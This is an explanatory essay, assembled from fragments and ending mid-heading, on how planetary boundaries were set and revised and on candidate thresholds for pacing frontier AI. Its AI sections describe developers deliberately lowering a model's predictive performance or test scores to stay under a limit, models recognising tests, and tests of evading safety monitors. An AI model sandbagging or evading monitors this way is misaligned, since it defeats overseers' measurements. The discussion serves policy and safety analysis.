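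Researchers redrew the freshwater boundary in 2023. The old variable was the volume of water people consume, about 2,600 cubic kilometres a year, which was well within the limit. It did not account for the water in soil or the effect of climate change on rainfall. The new variable is the share of land where rivers or soils are unusually wet or dry, and the boundary is the upper limit of pre-industrial variation. Sakschewski and colleagues calculate that, by this measure, the world crossed the soil-moisture boundary around 1940, decades before the 2009 and 2015 assessments rated freshwater use as safe.

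These changes had scientific reasons, and they did not all go in one direction. The 2009 nitrogen limit, which the group called a first guess, rose by more than three-quarters in 2015, when researchers based it on water pollution. The 2025 Health Check slightly loosened both freshwater boundaries. By the definition used here, these changes are revision, not drift. The underlying trends are also mostly bad, whichever boundary one uses, but the count doesn't measure how fast conditions are getting worse.

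### How the ocean crossed its boundary

The sea absorbs about a quarter of the carbon dioxide that people emit. The gas forms an acid, which uses up the carbonate that corals and shellfish need to build their skeletons and shells. Researchers track this with the saturation state of aragonite, the mineral in many shells and coral skeletons. Seawater dissolves aragonite when the saturation state is below 1. The group set the boundary at 80% of the pre-industrial global average to keep polar surface waters above 1 and most tropical reefs in adequate conditions.

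A percentage of a baseline moves when the baseline does:

Old boundary: 0.8 × 3.44 = 2.75

New boundary: 0.8 × 3.57 = 2.86

The measured average for 2024 was 2.84, which is just outside the safe zone under the new boundary but would be inside it under the old one. This difference is due entirely to the new baseline. The newer dataset shows a slightly less acidified ocean than the one used in the 2023 revision, which gave a value of about 2.8, although the long-term decline is not in doubt.

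Sakschewski and colleagues acknowledged this, explaining that recent models put the saturation state in 1750 higher than earlier work had assumed. Findlay and colleagues, who use the same models, show that the baseline depends on the date chosen. The models give 3.57 for 1750 and 3.44 for 1850, because carbon dioxide rose by about 12 ppm in between. A researcher who took 1850 as pre-industrial, as climate scientists usually do for temperature, would get the old boundary and find that it had not been crossed. Findlay and colleagues could find no reference for the original 3.44. When they needed a single baseline, they chose the higher figure as a precaution, which is a defensible judgment rather than an empirical finding.

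The ocean is also only 0.02 past the boundary, while Findlay and colleagues put the uncertainty in the pre-industrial average at 0.18. They estimated a decline of 17.3%, plus or minus 5 points, against a boundary of 20% with a similar uncertainty, and concluded that the ocean had entered the boundary's range of uncertainty by 2020. Sakschewski and colleagues cite this as an independent study that also found the boundary crossed, which overstates its conclusion. It also overstates the study's independence, because the two assessments share a baseline, and the scientist who led the work on that baseline is one of Findlay's co-authors.

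Findlay and colleagues also estimate that the change has shrunk suitable habitat by 43% for tropical and subtropical reefs, by up to 61% for the small swimming snails that feed much of the polar food web, and by 13% for coastal bivalves such as oysters. Some Arctic surface waters already dissolve aragonite, which the boundary was meant to prevent on a large scale. They therefore propose allowing a decline of only 10%, which the whole surface ocean had passed by 2000. Their evidence of damage is a better reason for alarm than the 0.02, and it suggests that the original boundary was too lax.

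### How chemical pollution crossed a boundary without a number

In 2009 the group listed chemical pollution but set no limit for it, because nobody could reduce many thousands of substances to one quantity. The 2015 revision renamed the category "novel entities" and widened it to include modified life forms, but still set no limit.

In 2022 Linn Persson and colleagues declared the boundary crossed anyway, in *Outside the Safe Operating Space of the Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*. They argued that companies were producing and releasing new substances faster than anyone could assess or monitor them, and that this alone put humanity outside the safe zone. The 2023 revision turned this into a control variable, the percentage of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing, and set the boundary at zero.

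Because the boundary is zero, a single untested chemical crosses it, so nobody needed to know the actual percentage of untested chemicals. Sakschewski and colleagues don't give a percentage and admit that it is difficult to assess. The variable also measures regulators' work more than harm to the planet. Ordinary toxicity tests would not have detected the damage that ozone-destroying chemicals did in the stratosphere. It is also unclear when testing becomes "adequate", since after decades of tests on bisphenol A, European agencies' estimates of the safe dose still differ by a factor of a thousand.

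Jahnke, Bai and colleagues (2026), several of whom also work on the Health Checks, now want to replace the zero limit. In *Planetary Boundary for Novel Entities*, they call it "unattainable and undesirable", since societies depend on many of these substances, and point out that the other boundaries tolerate some risk. They propose accepting a workable amount of uncertainty and tracking production, contamination and effects separately. They have not yet proposed a number to replace zero, and the 2026 Health Check again lists the boundary as crossed.

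### Limits where no threshold is known

The method is to find a natural threshold and set the boundary short of it. In *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis* (2012), Linus Blomqvist and two colleagues at the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, objected that six of the nine processes have no known threshold at planetary scale: land use, species loss, nitrogen, fresh water, aerosols and chemical pollution. Fertiliser runoff can suddenly turn a clear lake green, for example, but the world's lakes do not all change at once.

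Brook, Ellis and colleagues (2013) argued in *Does the terrestrial biosphere have planetary tipping points?* that land ecosystems could all tip at once only if the same pressure acted everywhere on ecosystems that respond alike, or if a collapse on one continent spread to the others. They expected many local shifts at different times instead, adding up to a fairly smooth global curve, because pressures and ecosystems differ greatly from place to place and oceans separate the continents. A smooth curve has no natural place for a boundary. A global total may also hide important local differences, since a tonne of nitrogen that does harm in an overfertilised Chinese catchment would do good on an exhausted African field.

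Rockström's group answered that it had never claimed a planetary threshold for every process. The 2009 paper had already distinguished the climate, the ozone layer and ocean acidity from slower processes, such as the loss of forests and species, which matter because they weaken the planet's ability to absorb shocks. The reply is accurate, but the method derives its numbers from thresholds, so it can't derive one where there is no threshold. Sakschewski and colleagues write that there is "no clear threshold" for ozone outside the polar regions, so they allow a loss of 5% from the 1964–1980 average. Nothing they cite favours 5% over 4% or 7%. The value is arbitrary in the sense used here, although the decision to protect the ozone layer is not.

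The dispute was sharpest over species. In *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018), Montoya, Donohue and Pimm called the science implausible and the policy pernicious. They argued that nobody had defined a testable safe operating space for biodiversity, and that ecosystems tend to lose function gradually as species disappear. The boundary of ten extinctions a year per million species is about ten times the natural rate, and would allow 80 extinctions a year if the world has eight million species.

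Rockström and colleagues replied the same year that their critics had misread them. They wrote that boundaries are set well short of any suspected danger and do not depend on a global tipping point for biodiversity. The critics asked in the title of their rejoinder why anyone would call this a planetary boundary if it was not planetary and the boundary was undefined. The critics have the better case on the number, which Rockström's group had itself called provisional. They proved less about the danger, because the absence of a known threshold is not evidence that losing species is safe. Montoya and his co-authors, who wanted stronger protection, never suggested it was.

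In 2009, the American biogeochemist William Schlesinger had raised a related worry in *Thresholds risk prolonged degradation*. People who know where a limit is may feel free to go up to it, allowing slow, diffuse damage to continue almost indefinitely. For example, to prevent a loss of oxygen in the deep sea, the group had set a limit of 11 million tonnes of phosphorus flowing into the ocean each year, roughly ten times the natural rate. But phosphorus damages rivers and lakes long before it damages the ocean. The 2015 revision responded by adding a limit on phosphorus fertiliser of 6.2 million tonnes a year, and the world now uses three times that amount.

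The 2015 revision estimated the flow into the ocean at about 22 million tonnes, twice the boundary. Sakschewski and colleagues used a newer model and estimated it at 4.4 million tonnes, well below the boundary, but their overview chapter still lists the flow as beyond the safe level.

It is hard to find a government that has relaxed its environmental protections because a planetary boundary had not been crossed, and with seven of the nine now crossed, there is little room left. The researchers add that their framework supplements rather than replaces local rules on pollution and wildlife. Still, ozone, the best success among the nine, gives Schlesinger some support. Governments agreed in 1987 to control the chemicals that destroy ozone, 22 years before the boundary existed. They then phased out most of those chemicals without asking how much of the ozone layer they could safely lose.

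### Who should draw the lines

*The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (Biermann and Kim, 2020) reviews another complaint that a small group of experts has made a decision that belongs to everyone. Nearly all of the 29 experts who first proposed the boundaries worked in Europe, North America or Australia. An early draft of the declaration for the UN's Rio+20 summit in 2012 referred to planetary boundaries, but the final text did not, partly because some poorer countries feared that limits would take priority over development.

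That fear had a basis, since going from 165 million tonnes of nitrogen to 62 million is a cut of more than 60%, and the framework includes no guidance on whose fields should get less. Steffen and colleagues replied in 2015 that it was never meant to provide any. They wrote that the boundaries describe what the planet can bear, and that how societies develop within them, including how fairly, is a political matter. But the boundaries already contain a judgment about acceptable risk, as the 2009 paper had admitted. Public descriptions tend to leave this out. PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) describes the boundaries as "scientifically defined guardrails", much as the Copenhagen accord attributed 2°C to science.

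The companies and countries that the boundaries would restrain have had little part in drawing them, so capture is less of a problem than it was with workplace limits. The drawback is that the boundaries bind nobody. They can also be hard to act on. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* notes that a business can't do much with a target for dissolved minerals in seawater, because it needs to know how much it may emit.

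One response was to build fairness into the limits. In 2023 the Earth Commission, an international group of scientists that Rockström co-chaired, published *Safe and just Earth system boundaries*. For each process the commission set one limit to keep the planet stable and another to keep people from significant harm, and the stricter one applies. For the climate, it set the safe limit at 1.5°C of warming and the just limit at 1°C, because people in vulnerable places suffer serious harm below 1.5°C. The world had passed seven of the eight global limits that the commission could quantify.

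The commission made its concern for people explicit, which the original boundaries had not done. It also widened scientists' role from deciding how much harm is unsafe to deciding how much is unjust as well. Sakschewski and colleagues take the broad agreement between the two sets of boundaries as a sign that both are robust, but the commission started from the earlier framework and shared its leading author.

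Jonathan Pickering and Åsa Persson, who had co-written the original 2009 paper with 28 others, took the opposite approach in *Democratising planetary boundaries* (2020). They suggest that experts estimate where thresholds may lie and how risk grows on the way to them. Citizens and their representatives would then discuss how much of that risk to accept, and governments would negotiate the result as "planetary targets", a name that shows they involve a choice. For carbon dioxide, scientists might describe the likely fate of the ice sheets at 350, 400 and 450 ppm and leave the choice among those levels to others.

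The proposal resembles the separation of risk assessment from risk management that American regulators adopted in the 1980s, and it has the same problem, because people make value judgments before anyone sets the final number. With aerosols, the choice of what to measure already involves such a judgment. Researchers chose the difference in haze between the northern and southern hemispheres as the global control variable because a large difference can shift the monsoons. By that measure the world is safe and improving, but the measure would also improve if the south became as polluted as the north. Someone who lives with Delhi's smog might have preferred a limit on the particles people breathe, and would have needed a say when the experts chose the variable.

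The structured expert dialogue before the Paris Agreement came close to such a division and is some evidence that it can work. Scientists described the risks at 1.5°C and 2°C of warming, and governments, including those of island states, then negotiated the target.

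## What AI thresholds measure

Researchers reclassified fresh water from safe to unsafe when they changed what they measured, and AI limits depend just as heavily on the choice of control variable. The people choosing it for AI also have less evidence to guide them. Scientists know roughly how carbon dioxide warms the planet, but nobody has a curve that relates a property of an AI model to the harm it will do.

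A good control variable should rise and fall with the danger, be cheap to measure (ideally before the danger exists), and mean the same thing at every company. It should also stay informative once companies have a reason to keep their readings on the permitted side of the threshold. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when officials start using them for control. For example, if drivers brake for a speed camera and accelerate once they pass it, the camera's readings are still accurate, but they no longer show how fast people generally drive.

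No candidate for AI does well on all four tests.

| Control variable | Link to harm | Ease of measurement | Comparability between developers | Resistance to gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Loose, and loosening as methods improve | Easy, even before training | Good | Fair: chips are hard to hide, but there are other routes to ability |
| Described capabilities | Closest | Hard | Poor: developers write their own descriptions | Depends on who does the testing |
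| Pretraining loss | Partial: misses later training | Easy for the developer | Poor without a shared test text | Poor |
| Score on a set of standard tests | Partial: general ability, not a specific danger | Fairly easy, but only after training | Good if everyone takes the same tests | Poor: a developer can hold scores down |
| Computation spent on capability research | Indirect: affects the speed of progress | Hard: someone must classify every job | Fair with shared definitions | Depends on auditors |

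### Training computation

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting text. They first split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A rule of thumb gives the arithmetic this takes:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would take about 290 days. A developer knows these figures before training begins, so a regulator could too.

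President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order presented this threshold as a stopgap until the Commerce Department defined better technical conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower, presumably because a specialised model could be dangerous at a much smaller size. Two months later, EU negotiators settled on 10²⁵ for the AI Act. The European Commission said this would cover the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini.

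Officials had no evidence that harm begins at either figure. They set both relative to the largest models of the day. The European figure was just below those models, and the American figure was just above them so that it would apply to the next generation. This justifies the rough size of each number, but the only reason to choose an exact power of ten is that it is round. The justification also stops holding as the models change. Some workplace limits were similarly based on the concentrations already found in factories.

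The reasons for basing thresholds on computation were mainly practical. Developers can count operations easily, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that models trained with more computation have so far tended to be more capable. A high threshold also exempts universities and small firms, which cannot afford such large training runs. But the Forum recommends computation only as a first filter to find models that need a closer look, because some small models may be dangerous and many large ones may be harmless.

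Better algorithms further weaken the link between computation and ability. Suppose they halve the computation needed for a given ability every eight months. After three years, a developer could achieve with 10²⁶ operations what would have taken 2.3 × 10²⁷ at the start. The threshold in the law would be the same, but models below it could be far more capable.

Later stages of training cause another problem. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and completed tasks. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the laws under preparation assumed greater ability would come from larger-scale pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering. The AI Act and California's law count reinforcement learning and other later training towards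 the total, but not the computation a finished model uses while working on a question, even though a model that can work for longer often gives better answers.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had replaced its stopgap threshold. California then used 10²⁶ to define a frontier model in a law that took effect in January 2026, and from 2027 a state agency must advise each year on whether to update the definition. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ has applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce it from August 2026. The Commission can also change the number without new legislation. Exceeding a threshold creates duties such as assessing risks, reporting incidents and publishing safety information, but none of these rules prohibits a model for exceeding it.

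California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may already miss many of the models it was meant to cover. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, which develops Claude, disclosed that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer operations than that. If his figure includes reinforcement learning, which the law requires developers to count, these models are not frontier models under California law. Anthropic would still have duties under the law if it has trained even one model above the threshold. Outsiders had assumed much larger totals, so computation is easy to measure mainly for the developer.

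### Described capabilities

A threshold defined by a capability, such as the Forum's example of giving instructions for making a pathogen, refers directly to a danger. It also applies however the developer produced the capability, whether with a huge training run, a better algorithm or long reinforcement learning, which is a large advantage over counting operations.

Capability thresholds are hard to measure because someone has to turn the words into a test. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the AI evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Two companies can mean different things by similar words. Harm also depends on how people use a system after its release, and the Forum points out that capability thresholds can miss this.

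### Pretraining loss

Measuring pretraining loss takes a text that the model has not seen and the probabilities the model gives to each token in it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Someone gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. Repeating this for every token and averaging the results gives the loss, also called log-perplexity. If a model gives the correct tokens of a three-token text probabilities of 50%, 25% and 40%, the result is:

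(0.69 + 1.39 + 0.92) ÷ 3 = 1.0

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 2.7, which means the model's uncertainty is equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens. Lower values of either measure mean better predictions, so a limit on loss would be a minimum that developers must stay above.

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using this measure for shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a system to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large body of data. Pachocki also published OpenAI's measurements, even though they show competitors where the company stands. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate values for three models. The last two columns below are calculated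 from these values, and the "typical" probability is a geometric average.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Unnamed newer model | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as models enter the window of about 0.68 to 0.70. He is extrapolating from recent progress and admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Nothing suggests that a model's behaviour changes sharply at a perplexity of exactly 2, which falls within the window. He also expects models in the window to be better at recognising tests and harder to audit with current methods.

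He asks developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and on how to challenge the safety arguments for them, by the time anyone first uses one. He also asks them to adopt "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He does not propose 0.70 or any other number for the first limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, have since called for limits of this kind.

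The window may be close. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year from then on, seven times as fast. Loss would take about three years to fall from 0.76 to the window at the old pace, and five or six months at the new one.

The acceleration may partly reflect how OpenAI measured it. The test text comes from OpenAI's own codebase, and the philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) doubts that this explains the curve but adds that OpenAI acknowledged using only a small amount of text. OpenAI also plotted loss against dates, but Raschka wanted it plotted against training computation, which would help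 show how much of the recent gain came from larger training runs and how much from better methods.

Unlike a limit on computation, a limit on loss would not become laxer as pretraining algorithms improved, because better methods lower loss just as larger training runs do. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought loss was "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

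### Equal loss, unequal ability

But much of the recent progress in AI happened after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models improved enormously.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It misses the large gains from reinforcement learning, a cap on it would push developers towards more of that training, and they could spend the time under the cap finding better ways to train models. He compared loss with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many standard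 tests into one scale. Faisal reports the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Epoch AI, the research group that created the index, estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 amount to about a year and a half of progress, with no visible change in loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

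A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". But the example is a little unfair to Pachocki, because OpenAI did not train GPT-4.5 to reason at length as it did o3. Later training achieves more when it starts from a better pretrained model, and stopping GPT-4.5 would also have stopped whatever OpenAI could have built from it.

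In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models overall improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. The result was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or other material, which somewhat weakens Ord's objection.

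If the figure held for the leading companies, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the figure would hold, because his models came from developers who were free to improve pretraining. Developers under a cap would put that effort into later training instead, which could make progress faster than he estimated. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic has the same concern and notes that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. A cap could therefore make models less safe at a given level of ability.

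### Different units and deliberate bad scores

David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, noticed that OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not in the same units. Loss is an average per token, and Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and their negative logarithms both add up to 117. One developer splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180:

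117 ÷ 130 = 0.90

117 ÷ 180 = 0.65

The second model would already be past Pachocki's window, though its predictions are no better. Several OpenAI employees answered that the post was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for this was easy. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens does solve the problem, and Ivanov made a similar correction. Part of Manheim's complaint was that a rule offered in good faith should not leave competitors to explain why it needs changing to be fair to them.

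The text is harder to standardise. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own data, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of their curves. A common limit would need a common text that no developer had trained on. Someone would have to write or collect that text, keep it secret and run it through unreleased models.

Even then, a developer near the limit would want its model to predict badly. Companies normally game tests by raising their scores, which takes more skill than lowering them. Ivanov gives the extreme case of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing that letter, because it assigns such text a probability of zero, but it could be as capable as any other model. More subtly, a developer could cut the probability its model gave to one correct token in every hundred to 1/150 of its former value. The average would rise by 0.05, from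 0.68 to 0.73, and the model would leave the window with almost no loss of useful ability.

Zach Stein-Perlman raised this problem in a comment on Manheim's post. Manheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be fairly trivial but thought perplexity was harder to game than most alternatives. He may be right about accidental distortion. The defence against deliberate manipulation is a test text that the developer cannot anticipate and an inspector who can examine how the developer trained the model. The same applies to scores on standard tests, which a developer could keep low by training a model to fail some of the tests.

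### Capping research computation

Stein-Perlman objected more broadly that a limit on finished models leaves companies free to keep discovering better ways to train them. Progress could then jump when the limit rises or someone steals the discoveries. He would rather restrict the research itself.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work. Each company would log all its computing jobs, recording who ran them, on which chips, and with what code and data. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then separate capability work, meaning jobs that make AI more capable, from everything else. Capability work includes training, experiments with algorithms, preparing data, and running the company's own AI systems for these purposes. The company would publish the share of computation in each category, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would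 check the figures. In the paper's example, capability work falls from 66% of a company's computation to 20%, and much of the freed computation goes to serving customers.

The control variable here is closer to the speed of progress than to the danger of any one model. It covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and the search for better methods, so a company gains nothing by moving effort from one to another. Some of the necessary data may soon be public, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists computation allocation as one of three measures that the company has begun to report about itself.

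Dean and Larsen admit that capability work is hard to define crisply and that edge cases are common. For example, a study of why models deceive their users might also show how to make models more persuasive. Dean and Larsen would count work that has both safety and capability effects as capability work. This discourages relabelling capability work as safety work, but it also penalises some safety research.

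Dean and Larsen propose that each report describe about 30 randomly chosen projects from outside the capability category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. A disguised project that used 5% of the computation outside that category would appear in a given report about 79% of the time. One that used 1% would have a 26% chance of appearing in a given report and about an 84% chance of appearing in at least one of six. Even if the project appeared, a misleading description could keep it from being caught. Dean and Larsen think their basic scheme is too weak to withstand determined cheating, but that further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

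A cap stated as a share also loosens as companies buy more chips. Once a company had 3.3 times as much computing power, 20% of it would equal the original 66%. And if better methods or AI researchers get more out of each experiment, progress could continue quickly with less computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has instead proposed that companies wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. A waiting period is easier to express as a number, but companies could still use older models in the meantime.

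### Combining measures

Pachocki wanted perplexity used alongside other measurements from the start, and Kaplan also favours a combination. Kaplan would measure ability after all training is complete, test directly whether models can evade safety monitors, and track how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Combining measures can close some specific gaps. Computation can be estimated before a training run starts, which allows early warning. Loss reflects improvements in pretraining that computation does not, and a test score taken after reinforcement learning reflects changes that loss does not. Several measures are also harder to game than one, unless the same trick works on all of them.

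But someone has to decide how to combine the readings. With a loss limit of 0.88 and an ability limit of 145 on Kaplan's scale, GPT-4.5 crosses only the first and o3 only the second. Both models would be stopped if crossing either limit were enough, but neither would be if a model had to cross both. The 2026 assessment of the planetary boundaries applied the stricter, either-limit rule to its two control variables for the climate. For AI, that rule would stop more of the dangerous models but also more of the harmless ones, and measurement cannot determine how to weigh missing a dangerous model against stopping a harmless one.

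Combining measures of general ability also does not show how they relate to harm. Loss, computation and general test scores all track overall ability, so their agreement may confirm only that a model is more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A developer can forecast the loss of its next model fairly well and still not know whether that model will be able to design a pathogen. Of the measures that could be combined, only tests for specific dangerous abilities address this, and they are the hardest to carry out.

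A combination also doesn't determine when a company may proceed. Pachocki makes this depend on a milestone in monitoring, which requires measuring how well people understand their models, separately from what the models can do. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody yet knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that nobody is likely to find out soon. If he is right, companies that reach a common limit will have to stay there indefinitely or cross it without the evidence they promised to wait for.

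## How a developer decides whether a model has crossed a threshold

To assess whether its model would help someone build a biological weapon, a developer tests the parts of the work that are safe to test and judges what the results imply for the rest, because it can't let people attempt the whole task. Toxicologists make a similar inference when they dose rats to learn about people.

The developer starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might attack, how they would do it, what stops them today and how much harm they could cause. It uses the scenario to write a capability threshold. Nobody can test for the threshold directly, so staff choose tests that stand in for it, such as exam questions about viruses or a planning exercise with volunteers, and set a cut-off score for each. Outside specialists also question the model and report what they learn. Under Anthropic's *Responsible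 Scaling Policy* (2025), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decided whether the model had crossed the threshold. They had to tell the board their decision before releasing the model.

### The choices inside one threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for new ones. An AI system crosses the threshold for new weapons if it can stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing them. Almost every phrase of the definition required a choice:

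| Words in the threshold | What Anthropic had to choose | Its choice |
|---|---|---|
| "potential for catastrophic harm" | How much harm counts | Consequences like those of COVID-19, or worse |
| "a well-resourced team" | Who the attackers are | For example, people with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| "end-to-end agent design and deployment" | How much of the work the model must make possible | All of it, from design to release |
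| "would otherwise require" | What to compare the model with | For example, a world with no AI better than the best of 2023 |
| "a small number of world-leading specialists" | How rare the expertise is | For example, hundreds of people |

Anthropic gives reasons for some of these values. It says it chose a kind of team that a real attacker could plausibly assemble. Its 2025 policy used 2023 as a baseline to show how much risk current generations of models were adding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) on biological thresholds explains the advantage of a fixed year. If developers compared each model with whatever tools were already available, the danger could grow a great deal without any single model seeming to add much. But Anthropic gives no reason for choosing hundreds of specialists rather than dozens or thousands. The threshold also doesn't specify how often the team must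 succeed. It covers what a team "could" do with the model, which might mean a 1% or a 90% chance of success.

In a footnote to the 2025 policy, Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for helping people with basic scientific training. Instead, it kept a confidential list of worrying abilities and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Forum. The list may contain good reasons, but the public cannot assess them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' frameworks from 2025 and found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. xAI did set a number, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That number measures how often a model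 refuses to answer, not how much it knows, and xAI did not connect it to any threat scenario.

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' biological thresholds. Most required the model's help to be "significant", "meaningful" or "material", which the Forum noted leaves each developer to judge how much help that is. The thresholds also used different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools of 2021, Anthropic with the online resources of 2023, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

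### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made such a choice about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold for helping people with basic scientific training develop weapons. But that model had improved on some biological tests, so Anthropic began preparing the stronger ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them.

The most direct test of Opus 4 was a trial with volunteers. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% without the model and 63% with it, an "uplift" of about 2.5 times. In its system card, the document that reports a model's test results, Anthropic lists this trial among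 several others:

| Test | Cut-off | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | Acceptable risk up to 2.8 times; significant added risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks, done by the model alone | Below 50% rules out a crossing; above 80% points to one | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| Virology questions with images | 22.1%, the experts' average | Above the cut-off, like its predecessor |
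| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Evading DNA suppliers' safety screening | A complete working design for at least one pathogen | None |

The results were mixed. The model scored above the upper cut-off on one virology task but did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions. Everyone in the planning trial made at least one critical error. Deloitte's specialists thought that the model substantially increased the risk at some steps towards a weapon, but that its mistakes would have stopped many attackers. The Forum recommends judging such evidence as a whole, though it concedes that nobody knows which combination is enough.

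Anthropic released Opus 4 with the stronger safeguards. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them, only that it could not rule this out. The uplift of 2.53 was below the cut-off but too close to it to settle the question. The safeguards included separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block certain biological information, rewards for people who report ways around them, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust these protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. In another report on the safeguards, it called the possibility of AI helping individuals obtain and use such weapons "uncertain and not yet empirically established".

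The planning trial was too small to show which side of either cut-off the model was on. Each group's average score had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If both averages could be wrong by that much, the true uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3 times, a range that includes both cut-offs. No model could have reached the upper cut-off of 5 in this trial, because the group without the model scored 25%, so even a perfect score would have been an uplift of only 4 times.

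OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated ChatGPT agent as having reached the company's biological threshold, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice.

By 2026 Anthropic was more certain about the threshold for known weapons. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model had "likely crossed" that threshold, since its specific, actionable information could save even experts substantial time. Anthropic's doubts were now about the threshold for new weapons. According to the news site gentic.news, the company concluded that the later Claude Mythos 5 had not reached it, but applied protections for new weapons anyway.

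### Who has to prove what

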